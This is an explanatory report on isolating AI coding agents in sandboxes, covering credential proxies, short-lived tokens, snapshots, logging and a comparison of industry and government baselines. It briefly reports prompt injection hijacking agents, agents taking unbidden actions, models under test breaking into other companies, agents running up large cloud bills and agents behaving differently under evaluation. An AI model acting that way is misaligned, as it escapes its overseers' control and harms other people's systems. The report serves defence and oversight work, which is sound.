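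A program with authority of its own can also misuse it on behalf of somebody who has less, and security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident behind the name. Customers of Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, shared a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory. They could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to change the billing file, even though the customer did not.

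Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which one it was using. He proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would have needed to supply a capability for the billing file, and didn't have one.

A credential proxy can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a service has one GitHub token for all its customers' repositories, and its proxy adds that token to every GitHub request. An agent working for one customer could then request another customer's code, and the proxy would fetch it. Box runs a separate proxy for each sandbox, which prevents this as long as the operator gives each proxy a different token. A token limited to one repository is also fairly close to Hardy's capability, because it ties the permission to the repository the agent is meant to use.

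Prompt injection can turn the agent into a confused deputy, since it holds its user's authority while reading text from strangers. A narrow token limits the damage, but the proxy can't distinguish a planted request from a genuine one if the token allows both. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, argues in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* that an agent that has read untrusted content should need someone's approval before it sends data out or does anything consequential.

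*Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that users learn to click "allow" by reflex when agents ask for approval too often. Operators should require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or deploying software, and use narrow permissions for the rest.

### Separate identities and credentials that expire

On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten tenets for managing agents' identities, which Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, presents with three co-authors. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets together ask organisations to:

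- give each agent an identity of its own, which they can trace back to whoever launched it
- keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable
- involve people when the stakes rise
- keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try
- record its actions in a tamper-evident trail that it can't alter

People often let agents use their logins. The logs then can't show whether the person or the agent did something, and the agent can reach everything the person can. Thakker would give every agent its own identity. An agent that does a job for the whole business, such as sorting support tickets, would have permissions for that job alone. When an agent works for one person, each request would also carry that person's identity, and the agent could do only what both are allowed to do. For example, if the agent may change ten repositories and the engineer may change three, and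 two are on both lists, the agent can change only those two.

Access should be temporary because most keys work for anyone who has a copy. NIST notes that many agents exist only briefly and says their credentials should be equally short-lived. A 90-day key stolen halfway through its life works for another 45 days, while a stolen 15-minute token works for 15 minutes at most. That is still long enough to download many repositories, so the token must also be limited to the ones the agent needs.

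Thakker warns that a short-lived token gives little protection if it is stored beside a refresh token, a long-lasting credential used to obtain new tokens. He also recommends tying each token to the machine that requested it so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere, though hostile code in the sandbox could still use the token. Combining short-lived tokens with injection covers both risks, because the proxy can obtain a new token for each request and the agent never holds it.

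Biometric Update reports that NIST says current standards and technology don't fully meet all of the tenets, and a practice guide with worked implementations is still to come. Buyers can't yet test a product against the tenets, but they can ask whether each agent has its own identity and how long its credentials last.

### Fresh sandboxes and cloned snapshots

Anything an agent leaves in a sandbox, such as a planted instruction or a copy of the last tenant's source code, can affect the next user. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies recommended single-use infrastructure for organisations that train or evaluate agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The same practice suits hosting companies, which should never pass a disk, cache or saved memory from one tenant to another.

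For long projects, an operator can compromise by keeping a tenant's workspace between sessions and rebuilding everything else from a clean image. This doesn't remove anything a hijacked agent has planted in the workspace. Thakker says recovery means cleaning everything the agent could write to, since revoking its credentials leaves the planted instructions in place for the next session. After a suspected hijack, the operator should therefore discard the workspace and restore an earlier copy.

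When a session ends, the operator should cut off network access and credentials before saving the agent's work. Box closes its proxy as soon as the sandbox begins to shut down, so a program can't use a secret during the shutdown. The operator can then delete the disks and any saved memory. Deleting a file often just marks its space as free, so it is safer to encrypt each sandbox's storage with a separate key and destroy the key as well.

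Many services start sandboxes by cloning a snapshot, a saved copy of a running virtual machine, because this is faster than booting. The snapshot includes the hidden internal state that the random number generator uses to compute its values, so two clones can produce the same "random" values.

Suppose a service starts 1,000 clones, and each generates a random 128-bit password for a database. Normally the chance that any two match is less than 1 in 10^32. If the clones inherit the same state and nothing refreshes it, all 1,000 passwords may be identical. A hostile tenant could then learn every other tenant's password by reading its own. The same problem can affect encryption keys.

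Some hypervisors can signal to a guest's kernel that it is a clone, and recent versions of Linux then reseed the kernel's random number generator. But programs that were already running may have their own generators, which continue from the state saved in the snapshot. The operator should take the snapshot before starting such programs, or restart them in each clone.

A snapshot also preserves whatever was in memory. If an engineer logs in to a package registry while preparing it, every clone may contain that login, even if the engineer deletes the credentials file before taking the snapshot. The operator should prepare snapshots without any real credentials, and add the tenant's files and a new placeholder after cloning. A snapshot of a tenant's paused session has to contain private data, so the operator should encrypt it and restore it only for that tenant.

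### Limits on resources and running time

An agent can harm its neighbours without reading their data, for example by running a test that never ends and uses all the memory it can get. The host has to enforce resource limits, because an agent with root could remove any set inside the guest.

By default, Box gives each sandbox two virtual processors, 2 GiB of memory and a 4 GiB workspace disk. It stops a command after 30 minutes and the whole sandbox after an hour. Box runs at most eight sandboxes per host by default, so together they can use no more than 16 virtual processors, 16 GiB of memory and 32 GiB of workspace disk. An operator can buy a host that can handle this total load, even if every agent misbehaves at once.

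Anthropic's sample container has similar processor and memory limits and allows at most 100 processes. The process limit matters in a container because a program that endlessly starts copies of itself would burden the shared kernel, whereas in a microVM it would mainly burden the guest's own kernel.

None of these limits covers what an agent rents outside the sandbox. Thakker told Help Net Security about agents on one engineer's account that spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. Stopping a sandbox after an hour doesn't switch off the machines its agent has already rented. To limit that spending, the operator needs a cap on the cloud account that the agent can't change.

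### Logs the agent cannot alter

If the logging program runs inside the sandbox, an agent with root can stop it or feed it false entries. The main log should therefore come from the harness, the gateway and the host, and the operator should store it on a machine that the sandbox can't reach.

In Box, a signing program outside the microVM signs each record and links it to the one before, so any later change to a record can be detected. If Box can't record an important event, such as the use of a secret, it stops the sandbox. This is sensible for work with valuable credentials, though a logging fault will also stop the agents.

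A signed record can still be false, because the signature shows only that nobody has changed the record since it was signed. In all the runs that Ghosh reports, the signing program used the same account as Box, so another program on that account could have forged entries. The agent could not have forged them because it was inside the microVM. Ghosh suggests running the signing program under a separate account and using a witness on another machine to detect rewriting.

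A log kept outside the sandbox also has gaps. If the harness starts a script that runs a hundred commands, Box records one command and whatever the script sends across the boundary. Operators can collect more detail inside the guest, but they should treat it only as a clue because the agent might have tampered with it. Logs can also leak secrets, and NIST warns that keys and tokens are often readable in them. Box records only the secret's name and where it went.

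### Example: pushing to a private repository

Suppose a customer asks a hosted coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository and push the result. The agent doesn't need a GitHub token for this, or even a connection to GitHub, because the service can do the pushing:

1. A program outside the sandbox gets a short-lived token that can only read this repository. It downloads the code, removes credential files and Git's own data, and copies the rest into a new microVM.
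2. The agent edits the code and runs the tests. If the tests need a database, it uses a temporary one with invented data.
3. The service stops the microVM and takes out a patch. If the patch changes a build workflow or another sensitive file, a person has to approve it.
4. A publishing program gets a second short-lived token, which can write to this repository. It applies the patch without running any code from the project, pushes the result to a branch reserved for the agent, and opens a pull request.
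5. The service revokes both tokens and destroys the microVM.

| Item | Where it is during the work | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Project files, without credentials | Inside | The service deletes them after saving the patch |
| Packages, test tools and the temporary database | Inside | The service deletes them |
| Token for reading the repository | Outside | The service revokes it, ideally right after the download |
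| Token for writing to the repository | Doesn't exist until the agent has stopped | The service revokes it after the push |
| Key for the AI model | Outside, with the harness | The service keeps it |
| Patch | Leaves the sandbox at the end | It becomes part of the pull request |
| Log | Outside | The service keeps it for a fixed period |

A token with write access to a repository can usually change more than one branch, so the customer should protect the main branch in GitHub's own settings by requiring a review before anyone can merge the agent's work. This protection still works if the publishing program has a flaw.

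Without Git's data, the agent can't look up why somebody wrote a line of code. If it needs the history, the service can supply a copy after checking old versions for keys and removing Git's scripts and settings.

The pull request is also a danger because many projects automatically test new pull requests on a build server. That server would run the agent's code, possibly with access to the company's deployment keys. Ghosh's example workflow handles this with three separate jobs. The first runs the agent inside Box and has the model key. The second tests the agent's code and has no secrets. The third can write to the repository but runs no code from it.

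A hijacked agent could still hide a flaw in the patch, and the reviewer might miss it. But it couldn't take either token, push to another repository or change the main branch by itself.

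## What do the published baselines require, and who checks?

By November 2026, there were at least five published sets of rules for agent sandboxes, three written by companies and two by government agencies. Most restrict the network in much the same way, but they differ on whether an agent needs its own kernel, and they include very little about hypervisors. None is binding law, so it matters who checks that operators do what they claim.

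### Five documents for different readers

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* appeared in January 2026. It comes from the company's AI Red Team, a group that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, and it is aimed at organisations whose developers run coding agents with their own permissions. The main threat it considers is prompt injection through a repository, a proposed change or a configuration file. The team considers three controls mandatory:

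- blocking network connections to arbitrary sites
- blocking writes to files outside the workspace
- blocking writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are

It recommends six more controls. An organisation should keep the agent from reading files outside the workspace, run the whole code editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox, and use virtualisation to give the sandbox its own kernel. It should also ask the user for approval every time an action would break the isolation rules, inject secrets from outside the sandbox, and keep code and secrets from accumulating inside it. The team wants organisations to fit all nine controls to their own risk tolerance, so even the mandatory ones are somewhat flexible.

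NVIDIA also has a design, Secure Agent Workspace, for companies that want to give each employee a persistent environment for an agent. Each workspace belongs to one user and isn't meant for serving applications to other people.

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* covers deployments from a developer's laptop to a service with many tenants. It lists security options but requires none of them, on the grounds that not every deployment needs maximum security.

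Australia's national cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with two US agencies and its counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that build or run agents. NSA (2026), one of the US agencies, announced it on 30 April, while NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) gives the date as 1 May.

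The newest document is a list of ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) published on 16 October 2026. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though it can also apply to those that deploy them. Its title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order requires US agencies to use that term for artificial intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are voluntary. The Vanguard USA quotes CyberScoop as calling them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

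The table compares the five documents. "Required" means only that the publisher presents the measure as necessary. A dash means the point is unclear from the descriptions of the document.

| Measure | NVIDIA's red team | NVIDIA's workspace | Anthropic's guide | Six agencies | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate kernel | Recommended | Required | Recommended for shared services and untrusted content | Absent | — |
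| Hypervisor rules | Absent | Free choice of hypervisor | Absent | Absent | — |
| Default-deny egress | Required, but users can approve exceptions | Required, with an allowlist from the security team | Recommended | Absent; human approval recommended for risky connections | Recommended |
| Credentials outside | Recommended | — | Recommended | Absent; short-lived credentials recommended | — |
| Disposable environments | Recommended in part | Persistent by design | One option among several | Absent | Recommended where possible |
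| Independent testing | Absent | — | Absent | Recommended | Recommended |

### Two opposite threats, one rule for the network

NVIDIA's red team worries about agents that obey an attacker, while the three US agencies worry about a "control incident", in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody told it to take. National Law Review points out that the agencies treat anything an agent does because of prompt injection as instructed, so the red team's main threat falls outside the agencies' definition. Both nevertheless recommend blocking every destination that isn't on an approved list. This is fairly strong support for default deny, because an operator doesn't have to guess which kind of agent it will face.

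TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the definition as a blind spot. The criticism is fair for incident reports, since a victim has lost the same data whether or not the incident fits the definition. It matters much less for sandboxes, because a gateway that blocks a connection does so whatever caused the attempt.

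The documents differ in who can make exceptions. The US agencies recommend a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway for any access the agent needs. NVIDIA's red team prefers to ask the user about unlisted destinations, while a company-wide list bans some sites whatever the user answers. It sorts actions in general into four tiers:

1. The company forbids access to critical files outside the workspace, and no user can override this.
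2. The agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files.
3. The company allows particular exceptions that a task needs, such as reading one named key.
4. Everything else is blocked unless the user approves it case by case.

Configuration files get the strictest treatment. The agent can't change them even with approval, so the user has to edit them by hand.

The fourth tier depends on the user reviewing each request carefully. The red team shares NIST's worry that users will approve requests without thinking, but still requires a new request for every exception. A developer with one agent and a good allowlist can probably keep up with the requests. The agencies' strict list is better for a hosted service whose agents run overnight, because the service can't rely on a user to review each one.

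The red team's DNS rule should also require resolvers, the servers that answer name lookups, to refuse names that aren't on an approved list. The red team recommends sending lookups only to trusted resolvers, but even a trusted resolver can pass on data hidden in a name.

The six agencies, ASD's ACSC and its partners, don't ask for a network allowlist. They recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as network egress, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. They also restrict the use of agents far more than the companies do, recommending them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, that would rule out most commercial coding agents, because companies usually treat their source code as sensitive. This restriction makes the looser technical rules tolerable, so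 an operator who follows the rest of the document without it loses that protection.

### Why NVIDIA requires a virtual machine in only one document

NVIDIA's red team requires egress control but only recommends virtualisation, while NVIDIA's workspace design requires a virtual machine. The two documents differ mostly because they address different threats.

The red team wrote about attacks that begin with planted text. It explains that network controls stop data theft and remote access "without additional exploits", and that the mandatory controls together block simple techniques the team has seen in practice. The mandatory controls are therefore meant for attackers who don't need a software flaw, while virtualisation is meant for the smaller number who have a kernel exploit.

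In the workspace design, virtual machines belonging to different people can run on one physical machine. NVIDIA reasons that an agent's main capability is running arbitrary code, and rejects containers because users on the same machine would share a kernel. It therefore requires at least a KVM-based virtual machine for each user, with a dedicated physical machine for stricter cases. A hosted model that only answers requests can stay in a container because it doesn't run arbitrary code. NVIDIA doesn't extend this exemption to an agent with a harmless-looking job such as summarising email, because the agent still writes and runs code to do it.

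Neighbours explain only part of the difference. NVIDIA also argues in the workspace design that code that escapes a container can evade all the other controls, and that argument applies equally to a laptop with no neighbours. If it is right, the red team's three mandatory controls depend on a fourth that the team only recommends.

The remaining disagreement is about how often a planted instruction will come with a working kernel exploit. The red team's ranking looked reasonable in January 2026, but Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and most of the year's other serious kernel flaws became public later, and AI systems found some of them. A company that adopted the mandatory list in January should probably now treat the virtualisation item as mandatory too, at least for agents that read content from strangers.

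Anthropic comes closest to basing the choice of isolation on the threat. It rates both gVisor and virtual machines "excellent" if the operator sets them up correctly, and says that the strength of an ordinary container depends on its setup. For services with many tenants, or agents that read untrusted content, it considers gVisor's extra isolation often worth the overhead. But it warns that programs which constantly open and close files may run 10 to 200 times slower under gVisor, a much larger slowdown than Maiti estimates for sequential reads. An operator running such programs has a good reason to choose a microVM.

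On isolation, the six agencies recommend that operators segment their systems to limit the damage when an agent fails, keep high-risk agents in separate domains, and deny agents write access to logs. A hardened container and a microVM both meet all three recommendations. The wording stays useful as products change because it doesn't depend on any of them. But a customer can't use it to tell a strong boundary from a weak one, which is the main purpose of a baseline for shared infrastructure.

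### What the documents leave to the operator

The largest gap is in hypervisor security. Anthropic warns that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends heavily on the hypervisor and device-emulation code, but sets no rule for either. NVIDIA's workspace design accepts KVM, Kata Containers, other microVMs or a dedicated physical machine. An operator could run an unpatched host, give the virtual machine monitor full administrator rights, let unrelated users share CPU cores, and still satisfy the design's isolation rule.

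The documents also differ on what should survive a session. The US agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, while NVIDIA deliberately makes its workspace persistent. The different uses justify this, since a test environment is no longer needed once the test is finished, while an employee needs to return to a half-written program the next day. The red team's intermediate rule is to have controls that keep code, intellectual property and secrets from accumulating, which an operator could meet by deleting some things and keeping others.

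Anthropic and the red team both recommend keeping credentials out of the agent's reach and injecting them from outside. The six agencies focus on how long credentials last. They want operators to replace permanent secrets with ones that expire when the job is complete, and to issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use. The earlier comparison of stolen keys showed that these measures work better together, but oddly, no document in the table clearly recommends both.

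### Should one rule apply to everyone?

In early 2026, NIST asked for advice on securing agents, and in March it received more than 80 substantive comments. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarise them in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank.

The filers agreed on a lot. Several, including the search company Perplexity and the security company CrowdStrike, argued that every system needs at least one layer of enforcement outside the model that follows fixed rules. Two research groups cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. Few filers, then, would accept a model's own refusals as a control. Filers most often recommended least privilege, isolation and monitoring while the agent runs. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, wanted virtual machines instead of containers.

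Most filers did not want a new set of rules, and many, including Amazon and Microsoft, asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks with overlays. An overlay adapts controls from a general catalogue, in this case NIST's SP 800-53, to one kind of system. This format would suit a minimum bar, since auditors already know the catalogue and could test each numbered control. The agent guidance NIST has issued since then mostly covers other topics. Its October publications cover incidents and identity (the ten tenets described earlier), and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise NIST's incident-response guide, with related guidance on autonomous agents. None of these documents settles what an operator needs to build before anything goes wrong.

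Trade associations asked for guidance that is voluntary, based on risk and not too specific. One of them, ACT, which represents app developers, added that NIST shouldn't assume everyone has the resources of the largest cloud companies, or small developers might be unable to comply. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that no other filer raised this point directly.

A hypothetical audit costing $60,000 a year illustrates ACT's concern. A service with 500 customers would pay $120 per customer, while one with 500,000 would pay 12 cents. A requirement for a formally verified hypervisor would have a similar effect, favouring AWS, which has spent years on its proofs. Small companies could meet a requirement for a separate kernel much more easily, because Firecracker, Kata Containers and gVisor are all free to use.

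Wallsten and Oh Lam accept that compliance costs fall harder on small firms, but they don't think large companies are about to take control of the rules. The filings came from model developers, cloud platforms, identity vendors, sandbox makers and others, and no single group is concentrated enough to dictate the result. This is a good argument that no one company will write the standard, but it answers only part of ACT's concern, because the number of companies involved doesn't change what a small developer pays for an audit.

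They worry more about how standards are set. Once NIST picks an architecture, everyone else has to build to it, and the company whose design won gains a lasting advantage. Their main example is agent identity, where several vendors are promoting their own approaches. The same could happen with sandboxes if a standard specified a product or a type of virtual machine instead of what the boundary has to withstand.

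This would change little if the standard were voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat a NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to adopt it. National Law Review makes the same prediction about the October practices. If they are right, operators should expect similar terms in their future contracts, and ACT's members have good reason to argue over the wording now.

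### Four ways to check

#### The operator's word

The simplest check is to take the operator's word. A specific claim, such as "every tenant has its own kernel", is useful even without an audit because a customer can put it in a contract and sue if it turns out to be false, which they couldn't do with a claim as vague as "secure by design".

But an honest operator can still be wrong. The open network in Anthropic's three incidents came from a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. Operators can also be slow to notice or report incidents. According to TechRadar, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. Even laboratories that watch their agents closely can miss an incident for ten weeks, so a customer shouldn't take a small hosting company's silence as proof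 that nothing has happened.

#### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can check what customers can't, such as the host's patches, the monitor's privileges and the procedure for erasing disks. Both government documents recommend outside audits. The six agencies call for regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to work with independent auditors and evaluators on their controls, monitoring and ability to detect incidents. They also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a test starts or resumes, so at least a named person has to answer for the decision.

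The six agencies don't define what counts as passing, so two auditors could examine the same hardened container and disagree about whether it passes. The operator also usually chooses and pays the auditor. Publishing the audit's scope would help with both problems, because customers could see whether the auditor examined the hypervisor or only the company's password policy.

#### Red teams

According to The Vanguard USA, the US agencies want operators to have red teams of both people and AI systems try to break the sandbox before they rely on its controls. Operators should use AI systems as attackers only where actions outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. That limit is sensible after a summer in which models under test broke into other companies. The agencies also recommend testing the monitors and placing canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something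 it shouldn't be able to reach.

When a vendor red-teams its own product, as Edera did, the vendor picks the attacks. An outsider with enough time and an incentive to succeed gives better evidence, which is why Google offers a bounty for attacks on KVM.

#### Customers

Customers can run some tests themselves without attacking anyone. Vaughan (2026) reports how much identifying host information is visible from inside several sandboxes. E2B and microsandbox revealed none, gVisor revealed two details, and Daytona, another sandbox service, revealed ten, including the kernel version and disk serial numbers. A customer who can read that much about the host has good reason to ask whether the host's kernel is shared.

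In the same measurements, neither microsandbox nor Daytona had a seccomp filter switched on inside the sandbox, so a customer who checked only for the filter would have wrongly rated them equally. Microsandbox gives each sandbox its own kernel, so a missing filter mainly exposes the customer's own kernel. With a shared kernel, it exposes one that other people depend on.

| Measure | What a customer can test from inside | What takes an auditor, or the operator's honesty |
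|---|---|---|
| Separate kernel | Signs of the host's identity | Which other workloads use the same kernel |
| Hardened hypervisor | Very little | Host patches, the monitor's restrictions and core sharing |
| Default-deny egress | Forbidden sites, the metadata address and DNS queries | The gateway's own privileges and patches |
| Credentials outside | Keys in files and environment variables | Where the proxy stores the real keys |
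| Disposable environments | Whether its own files survive a restart | Whether disks and saved memory are really gone |

Hypervisor rules are the hardest to check from outside, and the published documents cover them least. A customer who can't get an auditor's report on the host has to rely on the operator's word that it follows these rules.

### Comparing products that do different jobs

Buyers can also look for tests run by others. On 23 November 2026, Kudelski Security published *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), which compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox and OpenShell. The selection is useful because it covers both main approaches. Two of the products give the agent its own kernel, and the other two restrict it with features of a kernel it may share.

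nono is an open-source tool that limits an agent with Landlock, the same kernel feature that Sandlock uses. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) reports that once the limits apply, they last for the life of the process. On Windows, nono needs the built-in Linux system, because enforcement on Windows itself is still at the research stage. A newer feature gives each tool call its own narrow authority, so that an agent doesn't hold broad permissions for a whole session.

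NVIDIA describes OpenShell's Landlock and seccomp rules as "kernel-level isolation", meaning that the kernel enforces them. A buyer could misread the phrase as meaning that the agent has its own kernel.

Docker Sandboxes and microsandbox both use microVMs. Docker's president, Mark Cavage, told TechTarget that agents "break the container model" (*NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*). Containers assume that nobody changes the software after it ships, but an agent starts by installing packages and creating databases. Cavage sells the alternative, but this practical argument for a separate kernel doesn't depend on an estimate of how many flaws the kernel has.

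A single score for all four would hide what a buyer needs to know. In Red Hat's July test, for example, OpenShell would have ranked above the container with its own kernel if the score were based mostly on network attacks, but below it if the score were based mostly on kernel attacks. Readers of any such comparison should look at the results for each layer and the settings the tester used, since results under Docker's Open network policy are little help in judging Locked Down.

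georgebuilds, in *agent sandbox taxonomy*, grades nono, Docker's sandbox and 16 other products layer by layer, but actual attacks are a better guide than documentation. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, from September 2026, describes a trial of four sandboxes against six kinds of attack. The company tested Claude Code's built-in sandbox, nono, and two of its own, on an invented app whose settings file was full of API keys.

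None of the four blocked everything, though TNG considers each of them better than no sandbox. The test is hard partly because an agent normally has to read the project it is working on. If the keys are in the project, the sandbox can't easily hide them and has to control where they can go. An operator who removed the keys beforehand would leave the sandbox with no keys to protect. TNG has an interest in two of the four products, which makes its ranking of them all less reliable but its admission that none blocked everything more believable.

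### What a passed test can't show

Suppose a tester tries 18 different attacks and they all fail. If they were a random sample of all possible attacks, a sandbox vulnerable to 15% of possible attacks would still have about a 5% chance of passing (0.85^18 ≈ 0.05). For the same confidence that fewer than 1% would succeed, about 300 attacks would all have to fail.

Even 300 wouldn't be conclusive, because attackers don't choose their attacks at random. Someone who knows of an unreported flaw in the host's packet code will use it, and a thousand failed attempts against the monitor give no information about that flaw. A pass is good evidence that the sandbox resists the attacks in the test and close variations on them.

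Tests that use a live model have another weakness. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation. If an agent stays inside its sandbox during a test, the boundary may have held, or the agent may never have seriously tried to leave. Operators should test the boundary by running attack commands directly, as Red Hat did, and use live models to look for attacks that nobody has thought of.

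The agencies write that current evaluation methods can give different results after small changes in wording and capture only part of real conditions, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. This applies mostly to the model's behaviour, and parts of the infrastructure are much easier to test. A forbidden connection either succeeds or fails, and a key either is or isn't in a file, so an operator can check both thousands of times a day at almost no cost.

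An audit result also goes out of date. If a configuration error appears at a random moment between two yearly audits, it stays in place for an average of six months before the next auditor could find it. Probing every new sandbox avoids that delay for network errors, but not for an unpatched host. The US agencies say the operator should run a similar check after an incident, confirming that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms all work before any agent runs again. They also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. An operator could repeat these checks after every update to the gateway or the host, because an update can undo a setting that passed the last audit.
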